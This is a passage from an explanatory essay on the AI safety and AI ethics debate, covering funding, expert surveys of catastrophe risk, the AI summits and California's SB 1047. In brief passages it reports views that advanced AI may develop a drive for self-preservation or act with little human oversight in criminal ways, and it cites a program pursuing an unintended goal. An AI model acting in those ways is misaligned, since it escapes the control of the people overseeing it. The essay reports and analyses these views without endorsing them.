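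The donors were also different. Ford showed little sign of wanting to move its money to alignment, and without its worry about AI catastrophe, Open Philanthropy might well have funded work on malaria or pandemics rather than algorithmic bias. Public money is easier to move between the two fields, because a ministry with a fixed budget for AI research could spend it on either. According to *A Genealogy of AI Safety*, government funding for AI safety overtook philanthropic funding around 2023, as Britain, Canada, Australia and others paid for national programmes. The same survey counts about $268 million of venture capital in safety start-ups, but investors would be very unlikely to have given that money to a campaign against biased policing.

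Drawing researchers away from present harms might take less money than diverting grants. In *Field Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety*, Shazeda Ahmed and her colleagues study how the safety community grows. They argue that its online forums, career advice, forecasting, research and prize competitions give newcomers shared values and a shared idea of what counts as knowledge. Much of the community's money came from wealthy donors. In 2022 the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried's Future Fund paid for many such projects, and the community carried on after his exchange, FTX, went bankrupt and the fund closed.

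Ahmed and her colleagues begin with an imaginary computer science student who is interested in the ethics of technology. The student joins a group that reads *Superintelligence*, decides to work on the risks of AI, and ends up building language models at a technology company while reading safety papers in the evenings. In another reading group, the student might have chosen to work on bias. This is the most concrete way the safety community could take people from the ethics community, but the researchers chose not to study the ethics community in depth, so they cannot say how often it happens.

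If researchers often moved between AI safety and AI ethics, we might expect them to have co-authors in both fields. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, used keywords and a language model to pick out 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from 102,329 papers at 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. About 45 percent matched only safety keywords, 46 percent matched only ethics keywords, and 9.5 percent matched both. Among authors with at least two papers, 83.1 percent of collaborations stayed within one community.

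The gap is real but probably narrower than that figure suggests, because 51 percent of the same authors had used keywords from both fields. Roytburg and Miller also call the links between the communities fragile, since the best-connected 1 percent of authors lie on 58 percent of the shortest paths between the two groups. But when they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was still 52.9 percent, so most of the apparent fragility comes from research networks' dependence on a few prolific people. A clearer sign of separation is that only 16.9 percent of pairs of one safety author and one ethics author could reach each other through five co-authorship links, compared with 21.5 percent when the labels were shuffled.

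Much safety research also appears outside conference papers. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* describes how people worried about existential risk built their own intellectual community outside the universities. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, found no peer-reviewed conference devoted only to AI safety, so they collected many of the safety papers for their study from the websites of laboratories and individual researchers. They compared the titles and abstracts of 1,780 safety papers with those of 1,770 papers from the two main ethics conferences.

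The subjects differed in the expected way, but both groups worried about transparency, reproducibility, and weak governance. Money spent on these shared problems can serve both communities. A tool for looking inside a model might reveal a hidden goal or a racial bias, though someone still has to decide which to look for first. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh recommend that the two sides work on these problems together while being open about their other disagreements.

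The existence of separate communities doesn't show that one grew at the other's expense. The claim of diversion looks weak for private philanthropy, because the ethics groups' grants grew and the donors had different interests. It is more plausible for public research budgets and students' career choices, but nobody has yet measured how governments would otherwise have spent the money or which careers students would otherwise have chosen.

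### Lawmakers

A legislature can take on even fewer issues than a research budget can fund, because it can pass only a limited number of laws in a session. Emily Bender and Alex Hanna of DAIR argued in Scientific American in August 2023 that policymakers should rely on solid research into existing harms, including heavier policing of Black and Indigenous families.

President Biden's executive order of October 2023, the largest American AI policy of that year, covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs as well as more speculative dangers. Buolamwini herself called it "quite comprehensive". Members of Congress introduced bills on deepfakes, workers' rights and privacy in the same months, although introducing a bill does not ensure that it passes. In Britain, a House of Lords committee sided with the critics. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural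 imposition*, the committee said that apocalyptic fears were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers, but accepted that nobody could rule out a catastrophe.

Government agencies may face a sharper choice between present harms and future risks. Data & Society's *Ensuring AI Safety Begins with Addressing Algorithmic Harms Now* (2024) presents a letter from civil society groups about the US standards agency, NIST, and its new AI Safety Institute. The groups wanted to make sure that emerging concerns would not overshadow well-known harms. That fear is reasonable for a single agency, where the same staff may have to cover both. But the groups asked the institute to "continue" taking a broad view of safety, which suggests that its attention had not yet shifted.

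Müller and Spielkamp are more worried about who advises politicians. In 2022 a fellowship funded by Open Philanthropy placed a technology adviser with Senator Martin Heinrich, who then helped lead the Senate's work on AI policy in 2023 and 2024. People worried about catastrophe therefore had access to an important office, but the placement isn't evidence of what the adviser recommended, or that the senator neglected anything as a result.

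The claim about lawmakers is hard to dismiss entirely, because a committee that spends a day on extinction can't spend that day on present harms. Still, Müller and Spielkamp name no law on bias or fraud that failed because politicians were busy with extinction. The opposite happened in California, where, as Swoboda and colleagues point out, Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills against deepfakes and other fake content in 2024 but vetoed the one about catastrophic risk. He vetoed it partly because he thought its focus on the largest models overlooked the dangers of smaller ones.

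## Surveys that asked AI researchers about catastrophe

How much time politicians should spend on the risk of extinction depends partly on how likely extinction is. People often cite surveys of AI researchers for an estimate, and by 2026 the figure in headlines was usually 10 percent. Researchers have given that answer to several different questions, one of which counted a large financial loss as a catastrophe.

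Such surveys are older than ChatGPT. Bostrom and the philosopher Vincent Müller ran the poll that Dafoe and Russell cited against Etzioni. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2025) reprints the letter they sent to the 100 most-cited people in the field. In it, they asked recipients to reply even if they thought the exercise "futile or misguided", because the results would reflect researchers' views only if nearly everybody answered. In the larger surveys since then, most of the people invited have not answered.

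### The survey of 2,778 researchers

Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) describe the best-known survey in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. In autumn 2023, their research group, AI Impacts, wrote to about 20,000 people who had recently published in one of six leading AI conferences and journals. About 15 percent took part, enough to make it the largest survey of AI researchers up to then.

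Each participant answered one of three questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", shortened to "catastrophe" in the table. Earlier in the survey, nearly all of them had judged the long-run effects of high-level machine intelligence, meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

| Question | Answers | Median | Mean |
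|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of "future AI advances causing" a catastrophe | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Probability of "human inability to control future advanced AI systems causing" a catastrophe | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| As in the first row, but "within the next 100 years" | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| Probability that high-level machine intelligence turns out "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" | 2,704 | 5% | 9.0% |

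The answers in the second row should be lower than those in the first, because losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause a catastrophe and can't be more likely than all the ways combined. Different people answered the two questions, but AI Impacts had assigned the questions at random, and the same discrepancy had appeared in 2022. Naming a cause probably makes the outcome easier to imagine.

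The low mean in the last row is odd too. Respondents had to assume that the machines would exist, which should, if anything, have raised their estimates. But they also had to divide 100 percent among outcomes from extremely good to extremely bad, and people who have to leave room for good outcomes may give less to the worst one.

About 68 percent of respondents thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of that group still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5 percent chance.

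### A median of 5 percent and a mean of 15

A few very high answers can produce the large gap between the medians and the means. Suppose ten researchers answer 0, 1, 1, 2, 5, 5, 10, 20, 25 and 80 percent. The median is halfway between the fifth and sixth answers, so it is 5 percent, while the mean is 14.9 percent. If the person who answered 80 had not responded, the mean would have been 7.7 percent and the median would still have been 5.

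A journalist could truthfully write that the typical researcher in this group says 5 percent, that the average answer is about 15 percent, or that four in ten say at least 10 percent. The real answers were similarly spread out. For the question in the first row, the standard deviation was 23 percentage points, larger than the mean.

The median better reflects what a typical respondent thinks. The mean is more useful for estimating expected harm, if we treat every respondent as equally likely to be right, but a few very worried respondents can raise it a lot.

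### How 5 percent became 10

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* describes the headlines of January 2024 as variations on the claim that researchers saw a 5 percent chance of AI wiping out humanity. Those headlines presented the median of a very wide range of answers as a shared opinion. They also left out disempowerment, which could mean that people survive but never again control their future. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, accepts that this omission can mislead, because many respondents may have had something other than extinction in mind.

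AI Impacts ran the next edition in December 2024 but did not publish it until September 2026. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business site Portfolio, reports that 2,052 of 19,874 people replied, and that AI Impacts analysed 1,580 of the replies after removing those from people it had invited by mistake. The median answer to the general question was now 10 percent and the mean was 18.3 percent.

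The median had doubled, but the mean had risen by only about two points. People tend to answer in round numbers, so a small shift in answers can move the median a lot. If 49 percent of a group say 10 or more and most of the others say 5 or less, the median is about 5, but it rises to 10 if two more people in every hundred move up to 10. In 2023, between 41 and 51 percent of respondents answered at least 10 percent, depending on the wording. In the new edition, 51 percent did, across all three wordings. Researchers had probably become somewhat more worried, but not twice as worried.

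Other 10 percent figures were circulating by then. The L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) took its figure from one Anthropic employee's personal estimate. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a study of 272 experts, who judged 18 of 24 risks more than 10 percent likely to have catastrophic results by 2030 if things carried on as usual. The study's examples of catastrophe were more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, and a single bad hurricane can cause losses that large. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* reduced the 18 separate judgements to "a 10 per cent chance" of catastrophic harm.

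Chatbots now also give this figure. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) asked 241 models from 33 developers the AI Impacts question. It warns that their answers are not independent judgements and probably echo the training data, including published polls of experts. Asking a chatbot may therefore only reproduce the survey's results, not check them.

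### Who answers, and who doesn't

A reader of Grace's forum post *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) objected that researchers who were not worried about AI might never have opened the survey. Grace replies in *FAQ* that the invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress" and offered payment, so most people had no reason to expect questions about extinction. About 95 percent of those who started the survey finished it.

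She also looked separately at respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social impact of machines smarter than people. Their median was 5 percent, the same as for all respondents. This is good evidence that committed worriers did not produce the result, though it doesn't show what the 85 percent who didn't answer think.

Some groups replied less often than others. Women replied at about two thirds of the average rate and expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad. People who took their first degree in Asia also replied less often but gave higher estimates of the risk, so the two gaps skew the results in different directions. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) describes an earlier survey of machine-learning researchers in which respondents were less cited than non-respondents and more likely to work in universities. AI Impacts suspects that its latest survey has too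 few people from the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less.

Who answers a survey can greatly affect the results. Kestin and Soares asked a self-selected Harvard audience a question adapted from the first one in the table, and the initial median answer was around 50 percent, ten times the researchers' figure.

### When researchers expect AGI

AI Impacts also asks when machines will be able to do every task, which the table above calls high-level machine intelligence, and separately when they will be able to do every occupation. The dates below are when the combined forecast reaches a 50 percent chance.

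| Survey | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 |

An occupation is roughly a set of tasks, so the two columns should be close, but they are more than half a century apart. Grace and her colleagues do not know why. People who got the second question had first considered truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers one by one, and thinking about a specific job in detail may make it look harder to automate.

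Smaller changes in wording matter too. In 2023, half the respondents named the years by which a milestone would have a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance, and for every task they put the 50 percent point 17 years away. The other half gave probabilities for fixed numbers of years ahead and put it 34 years away. Grace and colleagues weighted both groups equally. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, adds that fitting a curve to each person's few points and then combining the curves requires several judgements, each of which can affect the published date. Both dates moved earlier in 2023 and again in 2024, and this shift is easier to trust than any single year.

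In October 2026 the technology site Cybernews surveyed 103 researchers, using an easier standard. It defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it was not trained for. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 22.3 percent thought AGI already existed, 24.3 percent expected it within two years and 19.4 percent in three to five. But 52.4 percent said AGI needed a fundamental breakthrough, so at least 18 percent must have said this while also saying that AGI already existed or would arrive within five years. Even in a random sample of 103 people, chance could shift any of these shares by several points.

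### Do sceptics just not know the arguments?

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, looked for reasons behind the disagreement. P(doom) is an informal term for someone's estimate of the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly authors from one large machine-learning conference. The 111 who answered rated their agreement with nine statements and how well they knew various technical terms.

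Opinions fell into two clusters. People who saw AI as a "controllable tool" tended to think that future systems would have no goals of their own, that humans could always turn off a misbehaving system, and that talk of catastrophe was overstated. People who saw AI as an "uncontrollable agent" expected advanced systems to develop a drive for self-preservation and wanted more caution.

The clusters' views overlap. Of all respondents, 77 percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43 percent agreed that such risks were generally overstated. Those shares add up to 120 percent, so at least a fifth of respondents agreed with both statements. The two views are compatible, since an engineer can think a danger is exaggerated and still want colleagues to work on it.

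Field found that the least concerned respondents were also the least familiar with safety concepts. Instrumental convergence is the fourth step in the argument for existential risk, and about 63 percent of respondents had never heard of it or knew only the name. In the paper's abstract, the share who had heard of it is just 21 percent, which is inconsistent with the 63 percent figure. Field concludes that people who want to communicate about AI safety should start by explaining the basic ideas.

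The survey doesn't show that ignorance causes scepticism, though the advice may still be good. People who are already worried will pick up the subject's vocabulary quickly, and those who find the subject silly have little reason to learn it. Only 9.3 percent of respondents were safety researchers, about ten people at most, and most of them came from the Cambridge fellowship Field belonged to, so they naturally shared both the terms and the concern. The most worried respondents also knew slightly less about ordinary machine-learning methods, so a sceptic could equally blame the worry on ignorance of engineering.

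Grace's larger sample gives the theory little support. People who had thought a lot about the subject reported risks that were similar to or only somewhat higher than those reported by others, and people who had barely considered it gave the same 5 percent median as everyone else. But someone can think about a subject a lot without knowing its arguments. To test how the arguments affect people's views, researchers would have to teach them, along with the best replies, to a random half of a group of sceptics.

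### Probable and important are different questions

A researcher can believe in a 5 percent chance of catastrophe and still worry more about something else. In 2025 O'Donovan and colleagues asked more than 4,000 AI researchers an open question about their concerns, and according to Portfolio only 3 percent named existential risk as their main one. Grace has criticised the survey for its 4 percent response rate, its method of choosing whom to invite, and its apparent exclusion of a fifth of the completed forms. These criticisms are fair, although the response rate for her own survey fell to about 10 percent in the latest edition.

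In any case, the result does not conflict with hers. When AI Impacts gave respondents a list of eleven worrying scenarios in 2023, 86 percent thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, more than for any other scenario. In the newer edition, 83 percent said so, while 46 percent said the same of very powerful AI with badly set goals. That is still far more than 3 percent, but AI Impacts respondents saw every scenario and could rate all of them as serious, while people answering an open question had to name their main concern without a list.

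Of the AI researchers surveyed in 2023, 54 percent said alignment was a very important problem or among the most important in the field, and 57 percent thought it was harder than other problems in AI. But overall, they did not think it was more valuable to work on today than other problems.

Survey respondents who are asked to choose between dangers tend to put human misuse first. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* reports that 37.9 percent of respondents in the Cybernews survey named malicious use as the main danger of the next ten years. Another 28.2 percent named structural effects such as the concentration of power, and fewer named misaligned systems. Yet more than four in ten saw at least a 10 percent chance of a catastrophe from AI this century. The 272 experts' answers were more spread out. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reports that 26.8 percent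 included weapons and cyberattacks among their top three concerns, and no other risk was chosen more often.

Opinion on the pace of development may have shifted more. In December 2024, 34 percent of the AI Impacts respondents said slower global progress would make them most optimistic, and another 34 percent said faster. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that by October 2026, more than half of the Cybernews group wanted to slow or stop work on the most advanced systems. The two groups answered different questions, and the Cybernews group answered weeks after a very public resignation at Anthropic, so the size of any real change is unknown.

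### Asking people who are good at forecasting

Knowing how to build AI does not make someone good at predicting its effects, so the Forecasting Research Institute also questions superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of prediction. IDM says an earlier tournament run by the institute put the chance of human extinction from AI this century near 3 percent. That was roughly the estimate of the tournament's AI experts. The superforecasters put it well below 1 percent, and months of discussion did little to bring the two groups closer.

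*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes the Forecasting Research Institute's standing panel, which surveys computer scientists, economists, other experts and the public every month. Many of its questions have answers that can be checked later. For instance, experts expected generative AI to assist with 18 percent of American working hours by 2030, while the public's median was 10 percent. In the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, experts see a roughly 25 percent chance that two more of the world's eight largest democracies will slide into authoritarianism by 2040 if AI progresses rapidly.

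The panel has also tried to define catastrophe in measurable terms. Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek version of a Bloomberg article, reports that in the spring of 2026 the institute asked about an AI disaster killing at least 10 percent of the world's population. A death toll is much less open to interpretation than "severe disempowerment", but it excludes futures in which everyone survives under the control of machines.

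The institute's announcement, *Introducing LEAP*, said the average expert gave a 23 percent chance to very rapid progress by 2030. A reader who checked the full report replied that the announcement had probably misreported the experts' responses.

### Can anyone test a p(doom)?

We can check a weather forecaster's predictions of a 70 percent chance of rain by seeing whether it rained on about 70 percent of several hundred such days. Nobody can check estimates of human extinction this way, because it has never happened and nobody would be left to check afterward. There is also no accepted model for calculating its probability. On this view, a p(doom) of 20 percent means only that the speaker is quite worried, even though it looks like a measurement.

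Hussein Abbass, a computing professor at UNSW Canberra, calls such percentages "absolutely unscientific" in Prothom Alo's *Doomsday tech*. Heidy Khlaaf, the chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, also objected in 2026 that nobody can test them. According to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*, Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about the chance of a catastrophe before 2050. Three mathematics professors in Gothenburg said 60 to 80 percent, others thought the evidence very weak, and a third group said that we know far too little to estimate it, an answer that a survey accepting only numbers cannot record.

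Grace does not claim that the forecasts are reliable. She replies that governments cannot avoid guessing, since any decision to rush or regulate a technology depends on some guess about its benefits and harms. She would rather have the open guesses of thousands of informed people than the hidden guesses of whoever is in charge. She also argues that the surveys refute the old claim that nobody who works in AI is worried. She is plainly right about that, whether the true risk is 5 percent or 0.5 percent.

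Forecasts about nearer events can be tested, and some already look too cautious. In 2023 researchers expected it to take about 27 years before AI could solve long-standing open problems in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem. By September 2026 the L.A. Times was reporting that people already used AI to answer mathematical questions that had been open for decades. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that in a 2025 survey one quarter of experts put the chance of AI solving such a problem by 2040 at 81 percent, and another quarter put it at 30 percent. The Brier score, a standard penalty for forecasts, is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If AI solves such a problem by 2040, the first group's penalty is 0.19² ≈ 0.04 and the second's is 0.7² = 0.49. If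 it doesn't, the penalties are 0.81² ≈ 0.66 and 0.3² = 0.09. A low penalty is a reason to give more weight to a group's views on the speed of AI, but a much weaker reason to believe its forecasts about extinction.

Grace's argument about decisions doesn't depend on a precise estimate. In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, Hanania points out that a quarter of respondents in the December 2024 survey gave 1 percent or less and a quarter gave 25 percent or more, and concludes that the field can't agree on anything. One of his readers replied that a 2 percent and a 17 percent chance of extinction justify much the same policy. That seems right, but a one-in-a-million chance would justify a different policy, so the estimates still have to be roughly right.

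In a 2023 study by Karger and colleagues, college graduates gave estimates of existential risk that were nearly six orders of magnitude lower when they first saw examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying by lightning, and had to answer in the form "1 in X". Grace thinks it is too early to draw strong conclusions from this. She argues that someone who really meant one in a million would more naturally have typed 0% or 1% than 5%, and researchers who have thought longer about AI do not give lower numbers. Showing the lightning examples to a random half of the respondents in the next AI Impacts survey would test whether experts are as easily influenced.

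Another of Hanania's readers pointed out that some people who give a low number may be assuming that governments will step in, in which case their optimism is no argument against stepping in. Better wording could fix this problem. The AI Impacts questions don't specify what respondents should assume about government intervention, but Kestin and Soares asked their audience to suppose that companies carried on largely unimpeded.

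## Catastrophic risk on government agendas, from Bletchley Park to Paris

Governments had to decide how seriously to take the risk of catastrophe while researchers still disagreed about its probability. At the first summit, held at Bletchley Park in November 2023, 28 countries and the European Union agreed that advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm. Fifteen months later, at the third summit, in Paris, the American vice-president said he had not come to talk about safety. Britain, which had hosted the first summit, declined to sign the closing statement in Paris.

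### The Bletchley Park summit

Rishi Sunak, then British prime minister, announced the first summit in June 2023, about a week after the extinction statement. It took place on 1 and 2 November at Bletchley Park, Britain's Second World War codebreaking centre. The UK government's *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) gives the summit's purpose as identifying next steps for the safe development of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models.

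In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023), the governments saw a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm", either from deliberate misuse or from "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". They did not mention extinction. Still, Hawking and his colleagues had complained in 2014 that hardly anyone was preparing for such dangers, and now the American and Chinese governments had both signed a text about them.

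The governments promised to cooperate in identifying the risks they shared, gathering evidence and developing policies, which could differ from country to country, but none committed to passing a law. More concretely, Britain set up an AI Safety Institute that month to evaluate advanced models. It was the first such institute with public backing, according to GovInsider's *UK pivots from preventive to defensive stance with rebranded AI institute*. The United States created its own inside the standards agency NIST, and Yoshua Bengio took charge of an international scientific report on the risks.

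Just before the summit, more than 100 trade unions, campaign groups and individuals wrote an open letter to Sunak, complaining that the summit left out the people most affected by AI and concentrated on speculative dangers. In the declaration, the governments called bias, privacy and human rights "critically important" and affirmed the urgency of dealing with them. But the programme of joint work at the end covers only frontier risks, so the critics were right about the focus of the new work.

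### Who paid for advice in Washington

Some American critics thought money had helped put catastrophic risk on the agenda. Bordelon (2023), in *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, reported for Politico that the foundation Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. It paid them through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit it had in effect created in 2022, and provided nearly $3 million for the first group of fellows.

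Three senators were helping the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, with AI legislation, and each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who wanted to require companies to get a licence for advanced AI, had a Horizon fellow who came straight from OpenAI.

The fellowships were a small part of the spending. Open Philanthropy had also given $97 million to a technology think tank at Georgetown University, and that spring it gave more than $15 million to the RAND Corporation for work on AI and biosecurity. A week after the Politico report, *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington* (Matsakis, 2023) described several new AI policy groups, most of them linked to effective altruism.

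Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, told Bordelon that the focus on existential danger would steer lawmakers away from bias, misinformation and privacy. She also thought that licences would entrench the few companies able to get them. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, expected Congress to deal with AI once and then lose interest, so it mattered a great deal which problems it chose to address. Others saw a conflict of interest because Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017 and its main funder, the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, had invested in Anthropic.

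Open Philanthropy's spokesman, Mike Levine, replied that it had taken no active part in choosing, training or placing the fellows. Remco Zwetsloot, who ran Horizon, said he did not screen applicants for belief in long-term risks or direct them to particular offices. Moskovitz promised to put any profit from Anthropic back into philanthropy. Levine also denied that the leading companies would benefit, arguing that rules for frontier models would burden OpenAI and Anthropic but not smaller developers.

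The reply about screening was incomplete. Open Philanthropy had written in August 2022 that the programme would consider people who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks, although it also said that it valued ideological diversity and expected no particular worldview. But Bordelon's evidence is about access, and he did not show that any fellow changed a senator's mind. Supporters and critics agreed that the network had grown largely because Congress had so few staff who understood technology. Zwetsloot argued that corporate lobbyists would overpower Congress without such people.

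### What SB 1047 would have required

In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047, a California bill that tested Levine's claim about who would bear the burden. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #40* lists the CAIS Action Fund among the bill's sponsors. The fund is linked to the center, which had organised the extinction statement.

The bill applied to models that took more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations and more than $100 million to train. AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), an archived copy of the text, defines the "critical harms" that developers would have had to take reasonable care to prevent. Apart from a clause for other harms of similar severity, they were:

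- Mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- Mass casualties, or at least $500 million of damage, from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure.
- Harm on the same scale from a model acting with little human oversight, in a way that would be a serious crime if a person did it.

The first two are forms of misuse, and the third describes loss of control in legal terms. A court could have applied it without deciding whether a machine has goals of its own or whether AGI exists.

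Before training such a model, a developer would have needed a written safety protocol, protection against theft and the ability to shut the model down quickly. Before releasing it, the developer would have had to test whether it could cause a critical harm, and could not have released it if the risk of such harm was unreasonable. From 2026 an outside auditor would have checked compliance every year.

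### The case for the bill

In *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell*, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) called the bill the "bare minimum". Under it, companies would assess their own risks and would not need anyone's permission to train or release a model. Many had already voluntarily promised to take similar measures. The professors thought some catastrophic risks could emerge within years, and complained that sandwich shops faced more regulation than AI systems that might cause a catastrophe.

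They also answered investors who had dismissed the dangers as science fiction, writing that if this were true, companies should not mind being accountable for preventing them. That does not follow, because a company has to pay for audits and lawyers whether or not the danger is real.

In September more than 100 current and former employees of leading AI companies urged Governor Gavin Newsom to sign the bill. Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024) quotes their view that powerful models "may soon pose severe risks", such as wider access to biological weapons. OpenAI, where some of them worked, opposed the bill.

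### The case against it

Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, made the best-known case against the bill. Li (2024), in *‘The Godmother of AI’ says California’s well-intended AI bill will harm*, argued that developers would be liable for misuse they could not foresee. She thought the required "kill switch" would devastate open-source AI because nobody would want to build on a model that might disappear. University researchers depend on open-source models, which others can download and modify. She also called it alarming that the bill did nothing about bias or deepfakes.

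Her objection to the kill switch looks weak because, under the archived text, a shutdown covers only the copies the developer controls. People who had downloaded a model could have kept using it. Her objection about liability is stronger. A developer would have had to guard against dangerous modifications by other people, unless those people spent more than $10 million on them, and nobody can control what strangers do with a published model. The bill might therefore have discouraged companies from publishing their largest models, though few open models then cost $100 million to train.

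The complaint about bias and deepfakes is a version of the argument that focusing on catastrophic risk draws attention away from present harms. Wiener told Goldman (2024), in *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate*, that other bills then before the legislature dealt with those problems and that "you can't do everything in one bill".

Yann LeCun also defended open-source AI. He thought Meta, his employer, would be fine, but The Nation (2024) quotes him as saying that "AI start-ups will just die". VentureBeat reports that when Hinton endorsed the employees' letter, LeCun wrote that many of the bill's supporters had a distorted view of AI because they were inexperienced and naive. That may be fair to some young engineers, but it can't explain why researchers as experienced as Hinton and Bengio supported the bill.

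Andrew Ng objected more generally, arguing in TIME that legislators should regulate applications of AI rather than the technology itself. He compared AI to an electric motor, which can drive a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb. Its manufacturer cannot guarantee that nobody will use it in a bomb.

The comparison works well for deepfakes, where the harm depends on what a person decides to make. It doesn't fit the third harm in the bill, because motors don't choose what to power. The boat-racing program of 2016 had a harmless application and still did something nobody intended.

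### Lobbying and the veto

The state senate had passed the bill by 32 votes to 1 in May 2024, before most of the opposition had organised. Over the summer, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) and the start-up incubator Y Combinator campaigned against it. In a letter to Wiener, a16z (2024) predicted that the bill would weaken America's global lead in technology, and other opponents warned that China would take the lead. Bengio and his co-signatories replied that China's own rules were stricter.

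Some claims about the bill went beyond its text. The Nation reports warnings that start-up founders could go to jail for innocent paperwork mistakes. An early version did require developers to certify compliance under penalty of perjury, but Wiener dropped that requirement, as even Ng acknowledged. Wiener also said the state could sue only if a catastrophe followed a developer's failure to test a model or reduce its risks.

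The bill divided people who usually agreed. Elon Musk supported it, while eight members of Congress asked for a veto and Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, called it "well-intentioned but ill informed", according to Fortune (2024). Dario Amodei of Anthropic first thought such regulation premature, but after amendments his company judged that the benefits probably outweighed the costs. OpenAI opposed the bill, though it would have had reason to welcome it if rules against catastrophe mainly protected the leading companies, as Raji suspected. This supports Levine only in part, because SB 1047 had no licensing system, which Raji feared most.

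Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. In his veto message, Newsom (2024) objected that a test based on a model's size could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models might be equally dangerous. He also objected that large models would face strict standards even when they performed basic functions. He wanted rules based on evidence and on where people used a system. But he agreed with Wiener that California "cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe".

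One of his objections implies that the law should cover more models, and the other that it should exempt more uses. They are consistent if the law should regulate how people deploy AI, which was roughly Ng's position. But regulating only deployment would miss any damage a model might do during training or testing, a period that Wiener's bill covered.

The lobbying cannot fully explain the veto, since Newsom had his own reasons. He did begin his message by noting that 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies were in California. He also asked Li to lead a group of experts on new safeguards. According to Fortune, she had vocally opposed the bill, and her start-up, World Labs, had raised $230 million. Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) reports that Pelosi thanked him for protecting small entrepreneurs and academics, while Wiener said "we are all less safe".

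A year later Newsom signed a milder law by Wiener, SB 53, which still covers catastrophic risk but mostly requires disclosure. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Analysts for the California State Assembly explained that developers would have to report serious incidents and publish whether and how they assess and manage such risks, but that the bill set no particular standard for them to meet.

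### Paris changes the subject

The second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, kept to safety and produced voluntary commitments. France and India chaired the third, in Paris in February 2025, and called it the AI Action Summit. The host introducing *Vice President Vance lays out AI vision very different from Biden administration's* (Shivaram, 2025), a radio report, described the summits as "becoming less and less about safety".

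The AI Action Summit closed with the *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025). The signatories praised the earlier summits' work on safety and listed "safe" among the qualities AI should have. Their priorities were wider access, innovation, jobs, energy use and international cooperation. They did not mention catastrophe or loss of control, and the only risks they promised to keep addressing were those to "information integrity".

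About 60 countries signed, including China and India, but the United States and Britain did not. A spokesperson for Prime Minister Keir Starmer told Reuters that Britain would sign only what was in its national interest. Judging by Vice President JD Vance's remarks to the delegates, the omission of safety cannot have been the only American objection.

Vance said he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" instead of AI safety. In the transcript, Roll Call's *Remarks* (2025), he argues that American AI should remain the world's standard, that excessive regulation could kill the industry, that AI should be free of ideological bias, and that it should create jobs for American workers. He added that restricting AI would unfairly help established companies. According to The Spectator's *Read*, he said that nobody would win the future of AI by "hand-wringing about safety".

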